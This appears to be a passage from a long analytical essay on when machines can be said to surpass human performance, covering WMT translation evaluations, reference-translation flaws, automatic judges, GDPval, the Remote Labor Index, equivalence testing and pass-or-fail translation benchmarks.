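Whether Dubformer beat the human translation overall depends on how accuracy and fluency are weighted. It led by 2.84 points in accuracy and trailed by 3.00 in fluency, so the two tie when accuracy gets 3.00/(3.00 + 2.84), or 51.4%, of the weight. The human translation wins if accuracy gets 50%, and Dubformer wins if it gets 55%. Claude 3.5 led slightly in accuracy but trailed by a lot in fluency, so it beats the human translation only if accuracy gets more than 84% of the weight.

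Five of the study's six authors work for Yandex, the Russian technology company whose system is in the comparison. That system came third in fluency and sixth in accuracy, so it benefits from a scheme that gives fluency more weight. It rises only from fifth place on the weighted error count to fourth on the sum of severity grades, though, and this doesn't directly affect how people compare with the two leading systems. The ratings are also public, so other researchers can recalculate the results. A larger limitation is that the study covers one human translation in one language pair, and a more careful translator might have led in accuracy too.

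### Ahead in accuracy, behind in fluency

The same split had appeared in Czech several years earlier. Raters scored CUBBITT, the Charles University system, above the human translation at WMT 2018 and below it in 2019. Its developers repeated the 2018 comparison with raters who could see the surrounding text. *Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, 2020) reports the results for six professional translators and six people with excellent English but no professional experience. The table gives the share of sentences on which each side scored higher, with the machine first; the rest were ties.

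| Quality judged | Non-professionals | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% to 26% | 49% to 33% |
| Fluency | 26% to 48% | 23% to 64% |
| Overall | 41% to 38% | 32% to 56% |

Both groups rated the machine translation significantly more accurate and the human translation significantly more fluent. Overall, the non-professionals had no significant preference, while the professionals clearly preferred the human translation. The professionals were more sensitive to lapses in fluency, and a statistical model of the overall scores suggests that they also gave fluency more weight. In the earlier dispute over Microsoft's Chinese system, professional translators also favoured the human version more than other raters did. The Czech results suggest that such a gap can partly reflect different priorities as well as greater skill at spotting errors.

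The raters' error labels help explain CUBBITT's lead in accuracy. CUBBITT added, omitted or altered meaning less often, while the human translation had fewer problems with ambiguous words and fewer fluency errors other than grammar and spelling. Errors from ignoring the surrounding text appeared in 11.7% of CUBBITT's sentences, compared with 5.2% of the human translation's.

The translation agency's additions and omissions were a major source of its accuracy errors, so the machine's lead in accuracy was partly a result of the instructions translators were given. In 2019, WMT explicitly told its translators not to add or remove information, and CUBBITT scored 86.9 overall to the human translation's 91.2. WMT didn't score accuracy separately that year, so we can't tell whether the machine would have kept that lead.

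Popel and colleagues also ran a test like the one at the speech conference. Fifteen people saw 100 single sentences, half translated by CUBBITT and half by the human translators, and guessed the source of each. Nine of them, including three professional translators, did not do significantly better than chance. As with the novels, this didn't mean the translations were equally good, because the raters who scored the sentences in context saw a large difference in fluency.

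It is too early to conclude that machines generally reached human accuracy first. In the WMT 2020 comparison by Freitag and colleagues, the best English-to-German system received 1.40 penalty points per segment for accuracy errors, while the three human translations received between 0.47 and 0.91. The human translations from Chinese into English also had better accuracy scores than the machines. The Czech and Russian results may reflect real differences between languages and systems, or merely which human translators the machines were compared with.

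Where a split does exist, there is no single crossing date, because each way of weighting the dimensions has its own. Suppose a machine passes people in accuracy in 2018 and in fluency in 2028, and that it gains on them at the same steady rate in both. If accuracy gets a share *a* of the weight, the machine passes people overall in the year

2028 − 10*a*

If accuracy gets 70% of the weight, the machine surpasses humans in 2021, and if it gets 30%, in 2025. Any year between 2018 and 2028 is correct for some choice of weights. More raters or a larger sample of articles would make the two endpoints more precise, but would not determine *a*, the weight on accuracy. Requiring the machine to lead on both dimensions would remove the need for weights and give 2028, though the date would then depend on which dimensions were included.

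A chess program, too, can calculate tactics more reliably than the champion but judge quiet positions worse. The result of the game combines these strengths and weaknesses without anyone having to choose weights. In the Czech comparison, the raters had to decide for themselves how much accuracy and fluency each counted. CUBBITT's translations met Microsoft's definition of parity when the six non-professionals rated them, but not when the six professionals did.

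## What happens when the human translation is no longer the best one?

The raters in the Czech comparison scored the human and machine translations side by side, so either could win. Most automatic metrics instead treat a human translation as the correct answer and count every departure from it as an error, so a machine can at best equal it. This did little harm while machines were clearly worse than translators, but it can hide further improvement once they are about as good.

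### How a reference limits the score

The German sentence "Der Zug fährt um halb acht ab" means that the train leaves at half past seven. But "halb acht" looks like the British "half eight", which means half past eight. Suppose the translator who wrote the reference confused the two and wrote "The train leaves at half past eight". The table gives the word error rates of three machine translations measured against that reference.

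| Machine translation | Right time? | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The train leaves at half past eight | No | 0% |
| The train leaves at half past seven | Yes | 14% |
| The train departs at 7:30 | Yes | 57% |

The only wrong translation gets a perfect score. Correcting the time in the reference would lower the second translation's score to 0% but leave the third's at 57%, because its wording would still differ from the reference.

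More generally, suppose the reference has a wrong word in a share *r* of places and the machine in a share *m*, and that both have the same wrong word in a share *s*. If they never make different mistakes in the same place, the measured error rate is

*m* + *r* − 2*s*

A perfect machine has an *m* and *s* of zero, so its measured error rate is *r*. A machine that makes exactly the same mistakes as the reference has a measured error rate of zero. The reference also gets zero when compared with itself, so no machine can score better than it.

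The same limit applies to transcripts, but one way around it is to score new human transcripts against the same reference, as Microsoft and IBM did, so that the reference's mistakes count against both the machine and the people. A machine can then score better than people, although its relative lead looks smaller than it is. If the reference is wrong on 2% of words, a machine with a true error rate of 1% and a person with a true error rate of 2% will have measured rates of about 3% and 4%. The machine appears to make 25% fewer errors than the person, when it actually makes 50% fewer.

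The other way is to correct the reference, as Faria and colleagues did for Switchboard. This works well for transcripts because a transcribed word is usually either right or wrong, but a corrected translation is still only one of many good ones.

Newer translation metrics compare meaning rather than exact wording, and some also use the source text, so they could in principle give less weight to a faulty reference. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested this by damaging reference translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean in seven ways, such as reversing a negation or adding a sentence from elsewhere in the document. It measured how often a metric gave a machine translation a higher score with the damaged reference than with the clean one. The two best metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, did so in 8% and 7% of cases on average. When one name was replaced with another, the figures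 rose to 27% and 23%.

An older metric, chrF, failed in 98% of the cases with swapped names, which is hard to explain. It counts the runs of characters that a translation shares with the reference, so putting a wrong name into the reference should normally lower the score of a translation that has the right name. The altered references may also have differed from the originals in some other way.

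### The reference as a contestant

Researchers can avoid the limit by having raters evaluate the reference as if it were another system's output. WMT does this, and Kim and colleagues collected the results of its MQM campaigns from 2022 to 2024, in which raters marked individual errors. English to German had two references in 2022 and 2024.

| Year | Language pair | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with a marked error |
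|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
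| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

A human translation came first in five of the six WMT contests of 2022 and 2023 and in none of the three in 2024. At face value, machines passed WMT's human translators that year.

But English to German is the only language pair that appears in all three years, and the raters, guidelines and kinds of text also changed. The choice of translator matters too. In 2024, one English-to-German reference finished three places above the other. In 2023, the Chinese-to-English reference lost to 11 systems, while human translations won the year's other two contests. The simplest explanation is that the Chinese-to-English translation was poor.

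Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. If eight teams submit almost equally good systems, a human translation slightly worse than all of them drops from first to ninth.

The share of segments with errors is a poor guide to whether machines translate better. The Spanish reference had the lowest share but ranked eighth, while the 2022 Chinese reference had one of the highest and ranked first. Several raters marked each segment of the Chinese reference, so at least one was more likely to find an error. The figures still show that it is unsafe to treat a reference as error-free.

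### Harder texts in 2025

WMT's next evaluation covered more languages. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human translation was in the winning cluster in six of 15 language pairs, though they give its cluster for only 13 of them. A cluster is a group of translations that the ratings don't clearly separate, so a human translation in the winning cluster may be tied with others.

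| Cluster of the human translation | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| First | English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese |
| Second | English to Chinese and Ukrainian; Czech to German and Ukrainian |
| Third | English to Czech and Russian |
| Fourth | English to Serbian |

The Icelandic and Japanese human translations were each alone in the first cluster. The Icelandic one beat the best system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 20 points out of 100. Less Icelandic text is available for training, which may explain part of that lead, but Japanese text is plentiful.

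These results don't continue the trend that the MQM campaigns seemed to show. WMT used MQM for only two pairs in 2025, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, and the human translation was in the first cluster in both. Anyone who had concluded from the MQM results that machines surpassed human translators in 2024 would have had to withdraw that claim a year later.

The organisers made the 2025 test hard by using a model to estimate how difficult each text was to translate and keeping the most difficult news articles, social media threads and speech recordings. Such texts are harder for people too, but selecting texts that are difficult for machines probably favoured the human translations. On ordinary texts, human translations might have won fewer than six contests.

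The translators from Czech had another advantage with the speech recordings. They corrected the automatic transcript against the video before translating, while the competing systems received the video and the transcript with its errors. The human translations into German and Ukrainian still ended up in the second cluster.

WMT used several translation agencies because a different partner paid for each language pair, and Kocmi and colleagues say this may explain some of the variation in quality. The gap between the Icelandic and Serbian translations may therefore reflect differences between agencies as well as between languages and machines. We can't tell how much each contributed, because no two agencies were compared in the same language.

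### Two kinds of human translation in 2026

For its 2026 task, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to post-edit machine output when producing references and planned to have no human reference for many language pairs. It still entered some from-scratch translations in the contest alongside the post-edited ones.

The first available ranking of post-edited and from-scratch human translations came from an automatic judge. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompted GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to look for errors of accuracy, fluency and consistency in every translation. It graded each error from 1 to 4, and the sum of the grades determined the translation's score. Post-edited human translation had an average rank of 1.3 across six language pairs, the best of any entry, while translation from scratch averaged 13.3 across seven.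 Only Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese had both kinds, and in each pair the post-edited version ranked first and the from-scratch version ranked 15th.

Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. FACET may score polished work higher than first drafts, or it may penalize translations less for staying close to the structure of the source, as edited machine output tends to do. They put off choosing between these explanations until the human ratings were available, and WMT released those in August and September 2026.

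*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses those ratings for 16 language pairs. WMT's raters also scored a set of machine-made references that the team had built for the same texts, so that set can serve as a common baseline for comparing the two kinds of human translation.

| | From scratch | Post-edited |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank by FACET | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| Rank by human score, averaged over segments | 1st of 44 | 8th of 44 |
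| Rank by human score, averaged over documents | 1st of 44 | 2nd of 44 |
| Average human score out of 100 | 83.7 | 80.5 |
| Machine-made references on the same segments | 78.0 | 74.7 |

The human raters reversed FACET's order. But the overall ranks mix different texts and languages, and Kanojia and colleagues treat them as descriptive only. The last two rows provide a fairer comparison. Translation from scratch outscored the machine-made references by 5.7 points and post-edited translation outscored them by 5.8, so the two kinds of human translation did about equally well. Their average scores probably differ mostly because the texts translated from scratch were easier to score well on.

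This comparison is indirect, and the machine-made references were better in some languages than in others. It is still hard to reconcile with FACET's 12-place gap, so that gap probably reflects the automatic judge more than the translators.

The way FACET adds up errors may be part of the reason. In the human ratings, translations from scratch had more marked errors per segment than post-edited ones (1.22 against 0.81) but fewer major errors (0.30 against 0.36). If a minor error costs 1 point and a major one costs *w*, the two kinds of translation tie when

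0.92 + 0.30*w* = 0.45 + 0.36*w*

which gives a *w* of a little under 8. Post-editing wins below that value and translation from scratch wins above it. The weight of 5 that WMT's researchers adopted for MQM would therefore favour post-editing, while the weight of 10 in the original MQM standard would favour translation from scratch. FACET's most serious errors cost at most four times as much as its slightest, so a judge with its scoring rule would favour post-editing even if it found exactly the errors that people found. The error counts come from partly different texts, so this is only a rough explanation.

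FACET is also unlikely to find the same errors as people. Most of the seven translations from scratch were into smaller languages, including Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin. A small model may be a poor judge of translations into these languages. For Ladin, a language of the Italian Alps, FACET ranked the open model GPT OSS 120B first and the human translation 15th, although GPT OSS 120B averaged 18th across all languages.

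Stronger automatic judges agree only modestly with people. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, had several models compare pairs of translations from WMT 2025 and measured their agreement with human raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model reached 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.31 for English to Russian, and no conventional metric exceeded 0.09. Rankings of whole systems are more reliable than judgments of single pairs because random mistakes cancel out over hundreds of segments, but averaging doesn't remove a judge's consistent preference for one style of translation.

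### Segments or documents?

Post-edited translation came eighth when Kanojia and colleagues averaged the human scores over segments and second when they averaged the same scores over documents. Averaging over documents gives speech far more weight, because each spoken document had only one segment while a software document could have up to 37. For the machine-made references, speech made up 20% of the rated segments but 66% of the documents.

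The translations post-edited by people beat the machine-made references by 19.5 points on speech, but by only 2.2 points per segment on everything else. WMT gave participants automatic transcripts, and raters judged the translations against the original video. A system that relied on the transcript would have translated the transcript's mistakes, whereas a translator with access to the video could have corrected them. Some of the human lead on speech may therefore come from correcting transcription mistakes rather than from translating better.

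The ratings also allow a rough comparison between people translating from scratch and the strongest machines. Most of the segments translated from scratch seem to be from Czech to German, English to Estonian or English to Icelandic. On those pairs, the six strongest systems beat the machine-made references by an average of about 3.7 points, and the human translators beat them by 5.7. The human lead of about two points is barely larger than the statistical uncertainty. Almost 90% of these segments are also in Estonian or Icelandic, and human translations into both languages were already in the first cluster in 2025. So the fact that translation from scratch ranked first in 2026 is weak evidence about larger languages.

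### When the baseline contains a machine

Post-editing is a reasonable baseline for a company that wants to know whether it still needs editors. But it changes what it means for machines to surpass humans on a given date, because the baseline improves whenever machine translation does.

Suppose a machine's translations score 80, and editors raise them to 85. A year later a new machine scores 86, and editors raise its output to 89. The new machine beats last year's edited translations but not the edited version of its own. A machine matches its own edited output only when editors can no longer improve it, which may happen long after machines have matched people who translate from scratch.

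Human editors still improve machine output. In *LocQE* (2026), raters scored English-to-German translations from a company's internal work. They preferred the human post-edit in 61% of cases and the unedited machine translation in 14%. The 14% may partly reflect edits that were a matter of taste.

A system can still outscore post-edited translations if the editors started from a weaker system's output or had little time. In the 2026 ratings averaged over segments, six systems scored higher than the post-edited translations, though not necessarily on the same texts. This doesn't mean that any of the six would beat an edited version of its own output.

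The result also depends on who does the editing. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) gave machine translations of specialised texts to a group of translators and a group of experts in language technology. The experts made over 10 more edits per 100 words than the translators did. The paper suggests that the translators were more familiar with post-editing and followed its usual guidelines, which may have led them to change less. If the translators hardly changed a machine's output, the machine would look nearly as good as people when measured against their versions, but much worse when measured against the experts' versions.

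### References that no person wrote

Any references supplied for WMT's 2026 metrics task are even further from independent human work. WMT (2026) describes them as machine output that people have post-edited or that an automatic procedure has selected and reviewed. Kanojia and colleagues produced the automatically selected ones. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents in up to five ways each, scored the results with metrics that need no reference, and used those scores to select one translation per document. GPT-5.5 then repaired 29 of the selected translations.

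The first method chose about 145 translations in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian where the task called for Kazakh, because they scored higher on the metrics than correct translations did. Adding a penalty for using the wrong language fixed the problem.

The quality of the references depended heavily on which model had supplied the translation. Where the procedure chose output from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the references scored within about two points of the strongest contestants. On the third of segments where it chose output from open models, most of them specialised in translation, the references scored 14 to 17 points below the strongest contestants, even though they were meant to serve as the correct answers for grading them.

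The machine-made references were still useful for ranking translation systems. On segments that also had a human translation from scratch, Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 systems by their chrF overlap with each kind of reference, then compared the rankings with the human ratings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the machine-made references scored 0.83 and the human ones 0.82. A reference can rank systems roughly correctly without being better than their translations, provided its faults don't favour some systems over others.

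A machine and the reference it is scored against sometimes make the same mistakes, which is the case in the formula where *s* is large. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the machine-made references and had the highest chrF score of all systems against them, but came only eighth in the human ratings. Shared wording may well have raised its score. Even if the references ranked every machine correctly, they couldn't show when machines reached human parity, because the comparison includes no human translations.

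### Better machines or worse translators?

The human reference may have lost first place because machines surpassed professional translators, or because WMT was comparing the machines with hurried, inexpensive human work.

The 2025 results are the best evidence that machines surpassed the human translators they were compared with. Human translations ranked below the top cluster in nine of 15 language pairs, even though the texts were chosen to be hard for machines. A single careless agency couldn't explain losses in so many languages.

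The evidence for poor references is mostly indirect. Two translations of the same German test finished three places apart, a Chinese reference came 12th in a year when two other human translations came first, and the human translations' clusters in 2025 ranged from first to fourth. These results show that the quality of the human work varied a lot, but not that the translators were badly paid or short of time. Hard texts or weak instructions could have had the same effect.

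I think both explanations are partly right, and they are compatible. A machine that beats an ordinary agency translation has passed a real human level, probably the one many customers pay for, but it may not have passed the best translators, whom WMT doesn't try to identify.

Machines could be said to have surpassed humans at English-to-German translation in 2019 or in 2024. WMT's raters put a machine ahead in 2019, but human versions led when professional translators marked up the 2020 translations, and again in 2022 and 2023. Machines overtook them in 2024. WMT left English to German out of its human evaluation in 2025. In 2026, FACET's list has only a post-edited human version for this pair, so those entries can't show whether a translator working from scratch would still lose.

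## Could a better test give such tasks a date?

English-to-German translation has two candidate dates partly because the raters, the texts and the human translators all changed between 2019 and 2024. A test with fixed conditions might produce one date. Researchers can ask raters which of two pieces of work they prefer, test whether the gap between human and machine work is too small to matter, replace scores with pass-or-fail rules, or define the milestone before any machine reaches it.

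### Turning votes into ratings

A rater who chooses between a person's work and a machine's produces something like the result of a game. The obvious crossing date is the day the machine starts winning half of these comparisons. Votes can also be turned into ratings by running the Elo formula from chess backwards. If raters prefer one side in a share *p* of comparisons, it leads by

400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*))

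points, so an even split gives a lead of zero. With many contestants, a computer finds the ratings that best predict all the votes together, so it can compare two systems that no rater ever saw side by side.

This avoids two earlier problems. Nobody has to decide how much each kind of error counts, and the human work is judged alongside the machine's instead of being treated as the correct answer, so the machine's work can be rated higher. But the raters decide who wins, whereas in chess the rules do, and a different group may pick a different winner.

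Even the screen layout may affect a test's results. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators assess nine machine translations and one human translation from English into Japanese. The translators saw one, two, three or four translations at a time, marked the errors and scored each translation out of 100.

| Versions on screen | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rank of the human translation |
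|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5 | 80.4 | 5th of 10 |
| 2 | 81.2 | 85.4 | Joint 4th |
| 3 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 3rd |
| 4 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 3rd |

Showing three versions at once cut the average time per segment from 78 seconds to 54 and reduced disagreement between raters, so the third row is probably the most reliable. The test covered only 97 segments, so some of the difference between rows may be due to chance.

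The contrast with WMT is harder to explain away. The texts came from WMT's 2025 test, where the human translation into Japanese ranked alone in the first cluster, but here two machines beat the human translation in all four conditions.

### GDPval

OpenAI has applied preference testing to a much wider range of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task took an expert about seven hours on average.

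For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the professional's work with a model's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. Every model attempted each task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

At launch, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. In December, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and called the model OpenAI's first to perform at or above a human expert level. That figure counts every tie as a win for the model, but OpenAI also published the results with ties counted in other ways.

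| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties not allowed | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

Experts called 21% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's comparisons ties. At that rate, two equally good sides would each have 39.5% clear wins and 60.5% wins or ties, so the right line for clear wins is 39.5%, not 50%. GPT-5.2 Thinking was above the correct line in every row. It had clear wins in just under 50% of comparisons, while the professionals had them in only 29%.

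OpenAI's own models, then, crossed the threshold between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. That four-month window is much narrower than the nine years of defensible dates in chess.

Disagreement among the experts doesn't undermine this date much, because random disagreement moves win rates towards 50% but not past it. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time. If ties are ignored and every expert has the same chance of picking the better work, that chance is about 82%. A machine that was worse on every task would then still win about 18% of its comparisons, and one that was better on every task would win only about 82%.

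A bias shared by the graders could skew the results. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style alone, and they warn that experts may have recognised some of the models' work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Experts who recognised machine work could have marked it up or down depending on whether it impressed them or they disliked it.

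Appearance also affected the experts' judgments. GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.1, which was strongest on layout and formatting, had the higher win rate. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mostly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by about five points, although part of that gain came from choosing the best of four attempts. The experts had to weigh accuracy against appearance, much as judges of translation weigh accuracy against fluency, and nobody recorded the weights they used.

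The date also applies only to tasks that came with full instructions and that the machine had to complete in one attempt, without asking questions. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Win rates at launch were highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer, so short tasks probably had an earlier crossing date than long ones.

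Later models did better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports wins or ties against professionals of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. After that, the published results no longer compared models with people. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results on GDPval-AA v2, a version adapted by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which gives the models Elo ratings but no win rate against professionals. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contain no GDPval result of either kind. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual scale means that Sol's work would win about 56% of the time. This helps someone choose between the two models, but it can't show when either one surpassed people.

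Using a model that appears in both tests to add a human rating to the new list could give a rating that is wrong by hundreds of points, because the gaps between models differ so much from one test to the other. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about 175 Elo points when both are measured by their results against professionals, but it leads the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 531 on GDPval-AA v2. Some of this difference may be due to the methods, since counting ties as wins distorts the first figure and the two tests may have run the models differently.

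### Would a client accept the work?

People can prefer one piece of work to another even when neither is good enough to use. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked in *Remote Labor Index* whether a client would accept the machine's work. The index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video production and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

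Evaluators compared the machine's work with the freelancer's on a three-point scale. The machine scored 1 if a reasonable client would reject its work, 2 if it satisfied the brief as well as the freelancer's and a client would accept it, and 3 if it was also better overall. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that scored 2 or 3. At launch in October 2025, the best system had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six of the 230 projects used for scoring. That starting point predates every model released in 2026, so it doesn't describe current systems.

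GDPval and the Remote Labor Index reported 47.6% and 2.5% within weeks of each other. The Remote Labor Index's stricter-sounding question about clients is probably not the main reason for the gap. OpenAI had experts re-examine a sample of the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, and they rated about 29% of its work in that sample as unfit for use, including 3% as catastrophic. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so if the sample was typical, about 18% of all its work was unfit for use. GPT-5 would then have scored around 82% on GDPval, instead of 39%, if its work had been judged by acceptability rather than preference.

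One remaining explanation is that the work itself differed. The freelance projects took more than twice as long as other benchmarks' tasks, and many involved design, audio or video rather than writing. The two sets of evaluators may also have had different standards for acceptable work.

Asking whether work is acceptable is practical, because a buyer cares more about whether it is usable than whether it is slightly better than somebody else's. This question also seems to produce more agreement. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. But high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators would agree once machines were close to the human level, which is when the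 date would be decided.

The human level is also debatable. Mazeika and colleagues rate the machines on an Elo scale with the human rating fixed at 1,000. On that scale, an automation rate of 2.5% corresponds to about 364, and a machine reaches 1,000 when evaluators accept its work on half of the projects. A client who rejected half of a freelancer's work would probably not rehire them. But most of the human work came from samples that freelancers had chosen to sell, and the researchers kept only projects with a successful result. An ordinary freelancer given the same briefs would presumably fail some of them. Researchers could set a better human level by hiring a second freelancer for each project and measuring how often evaluators accept that person's work.

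### Agreeing on a gap too small to matter

A win rate of exactly 50% is an unreliable threshold, because a machine could be at 49% one month and 51% the next. For many purposes, the machine only needs to be about as good as a person. Microsoft tried to express this in 2018 by defining parity as no statistically significant difference, but a machine can meet that definition just because the study is too small to detect a difference.

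Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Researchers first agree on a *margin*, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two tests, one to rule out that people are better by more than the margin and one to rule out that the machine is. If both tests succeed at the usual 5% level, the two sides count as equivalent. This happens when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

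Suppose raters score translations out of 100, a gap of 2 points is too small to matter, and the difference between the human and machine scores has a standard deviation of 20 points across passages. The table shows two possible studies.

| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 50 | 2,500 |
| Average human lead | 3 points | 1 point |
| Standard error | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Significant difference? | No (p = 0.29) | Yes (p = 0.01) |
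| 90% confidence interval | −1.7 to 7.7 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| Inside the 2-point margin? | No | Yes |

Under Microsoft's definition, the small study shows parity and the large one doesn't. This is backwards, because the small study can't exclude a human lead of 7 points, while the large one has shown that the lead is real but trivial. Equivalence testing would find parity only in the large study.

An equivalence test needs a lot of data. With the same spread of scores and a margin of 2 points, researchers need about 860 passages for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the two sides are exactly equal. Halving the margin to 1 point would raise that to about 3,400. For preference votes, a test with a margin of 5 percentage points either side of 50% also needs about 860 independent votes. The retests of Microsoft's Chinese system had around 200 judgements per comparison. At that size, the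 90% interval extends almost 6 points either side, so even a perfect tie could not have shown equivalence within 5 points.

The Switchboard telephone calls contain enough words for a real example. IBM's three checked transcribers had error rates between 5.1% and 5.6%. Competent professionals can therefore differ by half a percentage point, which makes that a reasonable margin. The intervals below use the earlier rough assumption that every error is independent.

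| Comparison | Machine's error rate minus the human one | 90% interval | Inside the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: Microsoft v. its vendor | −0.1 | −0.48 to 0.28 | Yes, barely |
| March 2017: IBM v. its best transcriber | 0.4 | 0.02 to 0.78 | No |
| August 2017: Microsoft v. IBM's best transcriber | 0.0 | −0.38 to 0.38 | Yes |

So Microsoft's claim of parity with its vendor on Switchboard holds under a stricter test than the company applied, and IBM was right to say in March 2017 that its system had not matched its best transcriber. But both October 2016 and August 2017 remain possible dates for parity, because the method can show that a machine is equivalent to certain people but can't determine which people it should be compared with.

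The margin also affects the date. If a machine gains one point a year on people, it counts as equivalent two years before it draws level with a margin of 2 points, and four years before with a margin of 4 points. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results, as in the Switchboard example, can also choose the year. They therefore have to fix the margin beforehand, preferably based on what a reader or customer would notice.

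### Pass or fail

Another approach is to drop graded scores. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) object that nobody can say what it means for a translation to be 90% or 86% correct. Their Last Translation Benchmark, released in September 2026, contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages, each with rules that a translation either satisfies or breaks.

One input is the Italian question "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" Most models translated it as "How do you say cheese in English?", which already contains the answer. The rule for this item requires "formaggio" to stay in Italian. An AI model checks each rule, and a translation passes only if it satisfies all of them. Because the checker is given the rules, it can catch a mistake that it would have made itself.

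Checking translations against the rules gives more consistent results than asking for a general quality score. Different checking models ranked the translation systems in much the same order, which closely matched the human raters' ranking. General AI judges agreed with the human raters much less. The table shows some results for the 911 text items that Zouhar and colleagues selected for evaluation; the human raters scored a separate sample of 317 items.

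| Translator | Passes every rule | General AI judge, out of 100 | Human raters, rules hidden | Human raters, rules shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who submitted the item | 99.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 83.3 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.2% | 80.0 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.9 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The general judge put Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of people on items where the model breaks a rule more than half the time, which supports the case for specific rules. But the last two columns show that the rules also change what human raters consider important. People led Gemini by 4.4 points when the raters hadn't seen the rules and by 22.7 points when they had. Raters who saw the rules probably noticed serious mistakes they would otherwise have missed, and also penalized mistakes that would not otherwise have bothered them.

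The benchmark selected items that most machine systems failed, so the 55-point gap in pass rates is not evidence that machines are still far behind. A contributor wrote an input, a correct translation and the rules, while the website produced translations from up to ten systems. The benchmark accepted the item only if the contributor's translation passed and all but two of the ten machine translations failed. Contributors made about ten attempts for each valid submission.

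A selection like this can make the better translator look worse. Suppose that, out of 1,000 ordinary sentences, a machine mistranslates 30 and a person mistranslates 50 others. The machine is more reliable, but if a benchmark keeps only the sentences that the person got right and the machine got wrong, the person scores 100% on those 30 sentences and the machine scores zero.

Zouhar and colleagues say the benchmark is a stress test, not an estimate of typical quality. But the weaknesses it finds also appear in systems that were not used for selection. Of the 29 models tested, 19 had never appeared on the website, and they also did badly. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, passed 21% of the items.

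The human score also has an advantage because the same person wrote the translation and the rules. When the researchers showed AI models the rules before translation, the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. Some rules practically give away the answer, so this doesn't mean the models could have handled the difficulties without help, but it does suggest that they mostly failed to notice them. Independent translators who had never seen the rules would also miss some difficulties, and their pass rate would be a much fairer human baseline than 99.1%.

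With such a baseline, the first release could have a clear, easily checked crossing date, which would show when machines overcame a particular collection of weaknesses found in 2026. New releases will contain inputs that newer models get wrong, so each would need its own date. A machine could outperform most translators at everyday work for years and still do worse than people on the latest release.

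### Milestones written in advance

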